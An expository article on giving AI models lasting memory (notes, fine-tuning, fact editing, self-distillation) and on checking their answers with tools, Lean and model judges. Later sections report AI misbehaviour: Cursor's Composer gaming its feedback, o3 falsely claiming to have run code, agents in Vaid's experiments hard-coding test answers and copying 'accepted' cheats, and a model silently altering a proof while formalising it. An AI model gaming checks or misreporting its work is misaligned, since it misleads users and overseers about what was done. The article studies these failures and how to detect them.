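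A more serious objection is that ARC-AGI-3 suits notes unusually well. ARC Prize points out that the benchmark's games have fixed, predictable mechanics and a narrow scope. A rule like "this switch opens that door" fits on one line and stays true for the whole game. Legal judgement, or a feel for what a particular judge will find persuasive, is harder to write down.

The case for changing a model's weights is that some knowledge can't be written down or looked up in time. *Language Models Need Sleep* compares the models to people with anterograde amnesia. A patient can manage a good deal with a diary, but has to know when to consult it, and reading it takes longer every year. If anything, the comparison understates the models' limitation, since people with this kind of amnesia can often still improve at physical skills through practice, and a model with fixed weights has no equivalent ability.

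The two approaches can be combined. Van Duijn and colleagues list further training, long contexts with compression, and explicit memory management as ways to give an agent memory. Frieder used both notes and training. The agents learned each new game through their files, but after six hours one of the submissions chosen for ARC-AGI-3 switched to weights that reinforcement learning had already improved. Frieder concludes that no single component accounts for the result. The rise from Sol to Astra also suggests that how well a model uses its notes depends largely on training, although that training happened before release.

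ARC-AGI-3 can't settle whether notes are enough, because it tests learning within a game, not over months of similar work. A better test would give one copy of a model a year of the lawyer's corrections as searchable notes and train a second copy on the same corrections. Both would then draft briefs for new clients. If the second copy's drafts were clearly better, and it had lost none of its other abilities, notes alone would not be enough.

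## Changing a model's weights after release

Saved notes help only if the system finds them and the model uses them. Training the lawyer's correction into the weights would avoid both steps. Developers can do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning will get a model to repeat almost any sentence, but it often damages the model's other knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s.

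### How a new fact damages an old one

Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which follows the same rule:

W_new = W_old − η ∇L(W_old)

W stands for the weights, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training example. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. L is computed only on the new example, so the rule does nothing to preserve what the model already knew.

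Suppose a model has two weights, w and v. Its answer to an old question is w, and its answer to a new question is w + v. The right answers are 1 for the old question and 0 for the new one. At the start, w is 1 and v is 0, so the model answers 1 to both questions and gets only the old one right. With a loss of ½(w + v)² on the new question, the gradient is 1 for both weights. A training step of size 0.5 moves w to 0.5 and v to −0.5. The new answer is now correct at 0, but the old answer has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

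Setting w to 1 and v to −1 would have answered both questions. The update changed w as well because training on the new question doesn't penalize that change. A large model has far more weights, but many facts share them, so the same problem occurs.

Replay mixes old training examples in with the new ones, and training on both together would find a solution that is right for both. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) objects that the amount of data to replay keeps growing as a model gains experience. Developers outside the original company also often don't have the old training data.

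Some of the damage comes from how training software sets the size of each step. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to tokens that rarely appear in the new text. Each training step raises the probability of the token that came next and lowers the others, so a token that never appears only has its probability lowered. These reductions are tiny, but Adam, a widely used training method, scales them up to full-sized updates. A small change to Adam removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven settings without harming the new learning. Repairing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%.

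### Editing a single fact

Early work on correcting individual facts tried to change only the weights that held the fact. The best-known methods are ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), both from Kevin Meng and colleagues. ROME treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. When the model reads a subject such as a company's name, the layer receives a pattern of numbers, k, and returns another pattern, Wk, from which later layers read facts about the company. In its simplest form, an edit that makes the layer return a new pattern, a, is

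W′ = W + (a − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives a, so the edit works for that company. If another company's pattern doesn't overlap with k, its output stays the same. If the overlap is 10%, its output shifts by a tenth of the full change. ROME uses a refined version of this formula to reduce these side effects.

Edited models can often state the new fact without being able to reason from it. After an edit that moves a company's headquarters from Paris to Rome, for example, a model may answer "Rome" when asked where the company is based, but "French" when asked what language people speak in the company's home city. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) attributes some of these failures to "hopping too late", meaning the model works out "Rome" only after the layers that could have supplied the next fact. Writing the edit into several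 layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 96%, which implies a rise from about 16% to 32%.

Writing out intermediate steps makes some editing methods more accurate and others less so. *EngramEdit* (2026) compares eight methods on 3,000 questions that need two to four steps. Its own method stores changes in a separate memory that particular word sequences activate, so an intermediate answer the model writes out, such as "Rome", can activate the updated entry. Writing out the steps substantially raised this method's accuracy on two-, three- and four-step questions, but three of the other methods became less accurate.

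*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that training a model on a new fact within a story always worked better than training it on the fact alone. The method remained stable over five successive batches of edits, which is a short test for something meant to last years.

### Twenty facts in a row

The lawyer will have many corrections, and they will arrive one at a time. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by writing twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Each update started from the weights the last one had produced. One fact was that zorvathine, an imaginary metal, melts when it gets cold. In some questions they asked the model to recite this fact, and in others to use it, for instance to work out whether a zorvathine container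 could hold liquid nitrogen.

Training on one repeated sentence taught the model to recite a fact without reliably reaching the right conclusion from it. Its scores were 26 to 28 points higher when graders accepted any answer that stated the relevant fact than when they required the right conclusion. Training on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points.

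Varied examples also reduced forgetting. After all twenty updates, the model correctly answered 46% of questions about the first nineteen facts, compared with 1% when it was trained on a single repeated sentence for each fact. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 37% and 3%.

The researchers taught the model one fact, then ten more. How well it retained the first fact depended on how they taught the later ones. When they taught the later facts by repetition, the model correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When they used varied examples for the later facts, it correctly answered 44% to 48%.

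The model had not entirely lost the forgotten facts. In 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The lawyer might ask about one precedent and get details of another that she had corrected more recently.

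The updates also made the model worse at unrelated tasks. Its average score on 100 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%, even with varied training examples. Supplying a fact in the prompt worked much better than training it in. The original model correctly answered 83.3% of questions that required using a fact when the fact was in its prompt. After twenty updates, it correctly answered about 46% of such questions from its weights.

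O'Neill and colleagues used a small model and mostly taught it facts that contradict common knowledge, which may be unusually hard to teach. The repeated sentences also changed the weights more than the varied examples did, so smaller updates may partly explain why the model retained more with the varied examples. The experiment is still a strong warning, because the lawyer might make twenty corrections in two weeks.

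### Updating only a few memory slots

In the two-weight example, changing only v would have avoided the damage. Lin and colleagues tried something similar in a model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, and the model reads only 128 of them for each token. New training then changes a few slots and leaves everything else unchanged.

Choosing the slots is the hard part, because some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers scored each slot by

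score = (reads of this slot / all reads) × ln[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

Each slot's score is the product of two factors. The first is the slot's share of reads while the model processes the new text. The second is ln((B + 1)/(b + 1)), where B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches in which the model reads the slot. If the model reads a slot in all 1,000 batches, the second factor is ln(1,001/1,001), or 0, so the slot's score is zero. If it reads the slot in only nine, the second factor is ln(1,001/10), or about 4.6. The model updates only the slots with the highest scores.

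They then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, updating at most 500 slots at each step. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, fell by 11%. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, reduced the score by 89%. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, reduced it by 71%. Updating every slot that the new text activated still caused serious forgetting, so the scoring was essential.

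The method kept working through far more updates than the twenty in the Qwen3 experiment, but the trivia test measured only whether the model could recall the facts, not reason with them. The method also needs a model with memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these to already pretrained models and again reports little forgetting. In the same tests, full fine-tuning taught the models little and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning.

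### Models that write their own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write varied examples for its own fine-tuning. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. It then trains the model on the lists that led to the best scores, so that the model learns to write better lists.

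The researchers used a model with 7 billion weights and taught it either one passage or 200 passages together. It answered these shares of the questions correctly:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With implications from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
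| With implications from SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. SEAL's lists worked about as well as those from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, when there was one passage, and better when there were 200. The model still got more than half the questions wrong, though it answered well when the passages were in its context window.

SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When the researchers taught it passages one after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually declined. Learning to write good lists is also slow, because each list takes 30 to 45 seconds to test. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage require 500 tests, which take about four to six hours if run one at a time.

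### Staying close to the original model

Models tend to forget less when trained by reinforcement learning than by ordinary fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train models on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

The amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original. The researchers measured this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

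KL = Σ p₀(y) ln[p₀(y) / p(y)]

Here p₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and p(y) is the updated model's. The sum is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition task.

Reinforcement learning keeps the distance from the original model small because it is on-policy: the model trains on its own answers. Training strengthens the successful ones, so the model tends to settle on a solution near where it started. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the model towards someone else's wording. In the image task, the researchers worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the original model's behaviour. A model fine-tuned on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the distance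 matters more than the method.

However, reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a new fact because it can strengthen only answers that the model already gives sometimes. A model that has never read about a precedent will almost never produce its name by chance.

Self-distillation is meant to avoid this problem. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as teacher and student. The teacher has a worked example or a document in its context window, while the student has only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. This transfers the new information from the context window into the weights through sentences that the model would naturally write.

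Researchers taught a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. They asked it both direct questions about the disasters and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
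| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Retrieval that always finds the right article | 91% | 100% |

This result is the best evidence that a model can use new facts in its weights almost as well as facts in its context window. But the articles were a single body of training material, so the result doesn't show whether the model would retain the facts after a series of later updates. In a separate test, the model learned three skills in sequence and kept all three. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak to be its own teacher.

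Longer sequences have produced worse results. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempts. After training on one coding task, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO learned mathematics faster and reached 56% on a competition test, compared with GRPO's 45%, but it fell to 34% by the end of the sequence. Its tool-use score ended at 10%, down from 49% before any of this training. Another version, whose teacher changed continuously along with the student, fell to near zero after the third subject. GRPO finished above its starting point in every category.

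The two sets of results are compatible, because damage that is small after one task can build up over four. Wang and colleagues suggest that SDPO copies the teacher's habits and mistakes at every token, and that a teacher updated from the student can pass those mistakes back. Distillation did not prevent the forgetting of facts either. In the Qwen3 experiment, on-policy distillation retained 27% to 31% of earlier facts, more than the 13% from fixed teacher answers but less than the 46% from ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples.

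### Weights that change while the model reads

Some designs update part of the network during use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, apply the ordinary training rule to the text in front of the model:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t of the user's document. In practice, the model reads about 1,000 tokens, and some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers are adjusted based on how well it predicted them before it reads on. A second set of weights in those layers stays frozen to protect older knowledge. Pretraining includes the same procedure, so the model starts with weights that these updates can readily improve.

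A 3-billion-weight model built this way predicted text at least as well as a model that could look back over all 128,000 tokens of a document, and ran 2.7 times faster. But it was very bad at recalling exact details. When asked for a pass-key hidden in a text of that length, it gave the right one 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the model that could look back.

The fast weights seem to have contributed nothing to that 6%. The model had direct access to its most recent 8,000 tokens, about 6% of the text, and a model with the same short window and no weight updates scored 7%. The updates evidently captured a document's subject and style, which help predict the next word, but not an arbitrary string such as a pass-key or, probably, a case name and its year.

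*Titans* (2025) uses a separate memory network that changes most when the input is surprising, and reports handling inputs of more than 2 million tokens. The paper came without code, and *Titans Revisited* (2025) says the results are hard to reproduce because the original paper left several design choices unclear.

Fast weights usually last no longer than a context window. *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that what a model learns through test-time training disappears with the context. A provider could save the changed weights for the next conversation, but every later document would then overwrite them, and the model would again forget what it had learned.

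*Nested Learning* proposes making learning last with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it and help restore it. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, modified this way, did better than other continual-learning methods at sorting short texts into a growing list of categories, such as types of bank enquiry. This task is very different from remembering a lawyer's corrections, and it doesn't test reasoning with new facts.

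### Learning from users in a commercial product

The clearest commercial example of learning after release is Composer, Cursor's coding model, which the company retrains as often as every five hours. Cursor described the retraining in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. In a comparison on live users, the retraining brought modest gains. It increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

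Composer also learned to exploit the feedback. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems, but they found the second only because they were monitoring how often the model edited code.

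Composer's retraining amounts to a very fast release cycle for one shared model. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to what the lawyer wants. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes selling weight updates based on deployment feedback as a service, with replay of past experience to limit forgetting.

### Why providers keep the weights fixed

Even if updates never caused a model to lose earlier knowledge or skills, providers would still have reasons not to update each customer's model. One is cost, though storage is a smaller part of it than people might expect. A full copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, which rules out private copies for millions of users, but a LoRA-style addition is far smaller. Shared weights also let one machine process many customers' requests together, and someone would have to test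 each customer's version after every update.

Privacy is harder to solve. If the lawyer's corrections changed weights that other people use, a stranger's prompt might reveal her client's details, and she could not reliably get them deleted. A saved note is easy to erase, but the Qwen3 experiment found traces of facts the model appeared to have lost. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a study that recovered supposedly deleted facts by rephrasing the question.

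Feedback can be wrong or malicious. A landlords' group could send thousands of false "corrections" about tenants' rights, and a model that learned from each one would pass them on to everyone. Composer's large batches protect against such attacks by reducing the influence of any one user, but they also dilute the lawyer's true correction. Private weights would limit the harm to the user who gave the feedback, but they would cost more.

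Safety testing may be the strongest reason not to change a model's weights after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, not the computing time. Benchmark results, outside approvals and reports from testers who tried to make the model misbehave apply to one particular file. An automatic test suite can run again within a five-hour cycle, but human testers can't repeat weeks of work several times a day. *In-Cell Learning* proposes updates that leave the released file unchanged. This would make it easier to check which file a customer has, but the old safety results may no longer apply if the updates change the model's answers.

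### What would count as success

A year of the lawyer's corrections, perhaps 500, would make a convincing test here too. Some should reverse earlier ones, since courts overturn decisions. A model of commercial size would learn the corrections one at a time, without seeing its original training data again. Testers would then turn off search and saved notes, start new conversations and ask questions that require using the corrections. The limitation would be gone if the model did about as well as an unchanged copy with the relevant correction in its prompt, if it remembered the oldest corrections as well as the newest, and if its scores on unrelated tests, including safety tests, had not fallen.

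This is a demanding standard because small losses build up. If each update preserved 99.9% of a model's other abilities and the losses compounded, only about 61% would remain after 500 updates. Preserving 95% would require each update to keep about 99.99%. The memory-slot method came close to that rate, with an 11% loss over 1,000 facts, but its test measured only recall. Self-distillation taught the model facts it could use, but not through a long series of separate corrections. Combining the two methods would be a sensible next experiment.

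## Checking answers with programs and other models

Changing a model's weights to stop it repeating a mistake is slow and risky. A program, another model or a person can instead check its answers and catch the mistake before it reaches the user.

### Proposing, checking and revising

Most systems with a checker run a loop in which the model proposes an answer, a program tests it, and the harness around the model puts the result in the context window so that the model can revise. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the harness as repeating a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each step.

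The model only writes text, so to use a calculator it writes a request in an agreed format, with the tool's name and the numbers. The harness recognises the request, runs the calculator and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from that result instead of a guess.

Suppose the lawyer's client has 90 days from 14 March to file a claim. A model that counts the days in its head may get the wrong date, while a date calculator gives 12 June. But if the statute allows only 60 days, the calculator will give the wrong deadline with perfect arithmetic. Other tools have similar gaps:

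| Check | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Wrong arithmetic | The wrong sum for the question |
| Running the code | Crashes, packages that don't exist | Code that runs but gives a wrong result |
| Test suite | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Wrong results on other inputs |
| Proof checker | Invalid steps in a formal proof | A formal statement that doesn't say what its author meant |

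Some answers are hard to find and easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1884, concerns maps built from polynomials. It holds that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, the map never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces. It sends the point (x, y, z) to

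((1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the map's Jacobian determinant is always −2. Yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can confirm with a calculator. This check holds no matter how unreliable the model was or how many wrong formulas it tried first.

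### The same checker on harder problems

Few checkers are that good. Suppose one accepts every right answer but also lets through 5% of the wrong ones. If p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, then

wrong share of accepted answers = f(1 − p) / [p + f(1 − p)]

For 1,000 attempts and f = 5%, this gives:

| Attempts that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
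|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 98% |

The checker is equally strict in every row, but a user who trusts it on easy tasks will be badly misled on hard ones. To bring the figure for the 2% row down to 17%, the checker would have to accept only about 0.4% of wrong answers, a twelfth of its current rate.

Retrying until the checker accepts an answer doesn't help. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, it would need about 14 attempts on average to get an answer accepted, and that answer would still have a 71% chance of being wrong. If the model can't solve the problem at all, every accepted answer is wrong.

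The formula also assumes that the 5% stays constant. In a loop, the model uses the checker's feedback to revise its answer until it passes, so it may produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts before it finds the right one.

### Two computer-checked results

Mathematics has the strictest checkers. The one most widely used for AI results is Lean, in which both the theorem and its proof are written as computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the kernel works properly, it rejects every invalid proof, even if a model submits thousands of them.

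On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had some groups of agents try to prove that this can happen and others try to prove that it can't. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents found a flow that breaks down. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force pushes it, and its energy stays finite.

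The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the proof, far more than anyone could read. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

The second result, which OpenAI released on 24 November, disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other by walking along at most three edges. Kalai (2026) explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that, according to the conjecture, the number of edges needed on any polytope is never more than some polynomial in its number of dimensions and sides. Kalai ran an open online collaboration on the problem in 2010, but it didn't settle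 the question.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts, a specialist, accepts the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without having looked at the proof, because it has a certificate from the proof checker Lean. Huiberts also reports, relying on an AI for the figure, that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Writing that number out would take ten billion billion digits, so nobody will ever check the result by building the shape and counting its edges.

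Many AI results have no such certificate. In early October OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical papers by an unreleased model. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) lists 188 of them and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### What a proof checker certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided that the kernel has no relevant bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of such a bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition, which let it accept a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent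 checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug there.

Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the report. Their longer-term response was to ship Lean with four extra kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of these, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude models wrote both con-leche and that proof under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. When Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians rushed to check it with con-leche (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). A false theorem would now have to exploit different bugs in several programs at once.

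A much more common problem is a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A natural translation into Lean leaves out the requirement that the set be nonempty. The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no maximum, so the translated statement is false. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading AI system's translations changed the meaning.

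Lean's conventions cause many of these errors. Its natural numbers start at 0 and have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, attributes 103 of its faulty statements, or 35%, to subtleties like these.

A mistake in a formal statement is more dangerous when it makes a hard theorem easy to prove than when it makes the theorem false, because a false statement will probably leave the prover stuck. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* contained a version of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, which concerns geometric objects called varieties. Its definitions accidentally excluded every variety with points in it, so the formal statement was trivially true. An AI system could have proved it in seconds, and the kernel would have correctly accepted the proof.

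Writing the target statement before anyone attempts a proof gives people time to inspect it and stops a model from substituting an easier one. Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) recommend this for open problems, but warn that the target itself can be wrong. For Navier–Stokes, the prize rules list four acceptable statements, and Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives a separate Lean version of all four for comparison. A reader needs to check about a page of definitions, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

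The kernel also doesn't check explanations written in English. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user could easily have concluded that the original proof was right.

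Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and uses a different sum to reach its conclusion. They accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to referee it.

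If people use Lean to grade written work, it matters how often the translation hides an error. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, translates each step into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the software kept adjusting the step until it compiled. Even a perfect checker can miss an error if the model changes the step while translating it.

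Formalising a text can expose mistakes that a reader would miss. The link blog skybrian quotes a mathematician who had Fable and ChatGPT write an introduction to a topic needed for a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A company's formalisation tool then found an explicit counterexample to one of the introduction's claims.

### Do models need outside checkers?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued for years that language models can't reliably plan or check their own plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), written with colleagues, presents the case. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. They argue that a model produces plans by recalling patterns from similar text. Even if checking is easier than solving, a model that checks the same way gains no advantage from that. They recommend using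 the model to propose ideas and a conventional program, with guaranteed correctness, to accept or reject them.

Results from reasoning models have overturned part of this. When Kambhampati's own group tested OpenAI's o1-preview later in 2024, the model solved 97.8% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, but only 52.8% when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. This suggests that familiar wording still mattered a good deal.

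The Navier–Stokes result is a harder test of the claim. According to OpenAI, the agents had the proof before GPT-6 Astra began the Lean version. They could run code and read one another's work, but OpenAI's account doesn't indicate that a proof checker guided the search. The models could hardly have reached a true and provable theorem through such a long argument if they had no ability to tell good steps from bad ones.

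A defender of Kambhampati could reply that external checking still happens, but during training, when programs reward correct answers in mathematics and coding. That seems right, and it would also explain why models check their own work better in those subjects than in tenancy law. But a defender who says this concedes that a trained model can do some of its own checking.

The practical part of Kambhampati's position has held up much better. Readers of OpenAI's October collection can't tell from the papers alone which of the unformalised results have errors, and judging by its warning, OpenAI can't either. People usually need an outside checker to know that a model's answer is right, even though the model may no longer need one to find it.

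### Tool calls and reports that are false

Tools also give a model new ways to be wrong. It may call a tool that doesn't exist, or use an option that a real tool doesn't have. The harness can reject most of these calls by checking them against its list of tools. Invented packages and functions in the code a model writes are harder to screen, and web search did not reliably remove them in tests by Fan and colleagues.

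False reports of work are more serious, because a user who believes them may skip a check. In 2025 the research group Transluce found that responses from a pre-release version of o3 sometimes included false claims that it had run code, in one case on a MacBook Pro, although it had no way to run any. OpenAI later estimated that 4.8% of o3's responses in ordinary ChatGPT use were deceptive in some way, including false claims about completed actions, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Those figures are more than a year old, and newer models may differ.

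The remedy is to take the report from the harness, which logs every command it runs, rather than from the model. If the model writes that all 40 tests passed but the log has no test run, a simple program can flag the contradiction. If the lawyer's chatbot claims to have confirmed a case in a database, the interface could show the database's reply next to the claim.

### Code written to pass the tests

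Real test results can also be misleading, because a model can earn a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a test checks that a program returns 7 for the input [3, 1, 2], a model can write code that recognises that input and returns 7 without solving the general problem.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem included one visible test with a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write special code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In terms of the earlier calculation, p was zero, and nearly every passing submission was a cheat.

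Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a file of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the file was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one line, given only to the teams, which said that a submission would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated.

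Cheating then spread. Once the file contained a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No cheats in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

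Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not be true of every Anthropic model or set-up, since Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The agents seem to have taken the label as permission. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The agents could still see that the cheat worked, which may be why 68% copied it anyway. A warning from an honest teammate helped a great deal if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the file had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted".

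The cheating habit carried over in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%, so little of the habit carried over through the notes. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Yet on the next problem, all 3,055 agents in those networks followed the rule.

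These rates show that one bad test can affect far more than the submission it grades. They don't measure how often coding agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tests are correct and an honest solution can pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which an agent can't read and so can't write special code for. Lean has held up better so far. Breitner has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

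### Models as judges

A reviewer that reads the code can catch a cheat that passes the tests. Vaid used gpt-5.6-luna to review gpt-5.6-luna's work, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A model can therefore recognise a fault that it would often commit itself, at least when the instructions state the rule and the fault is visible in the code. Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading, though. Another 172 agents each saw a reviewed cheat, nearly always marked "rejected", and 59 of them cheated.

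Several models can also check one another while they work. Scientific American describes a successful OpenAI prompt that had a model delegate parts of a proof to up to 64 agents. It says this kind of collaboration is known to reduce false proofs and invented references.

Models used as judges are worse at catching errors that they would make themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, perhaps because they are trained on much of the same text.

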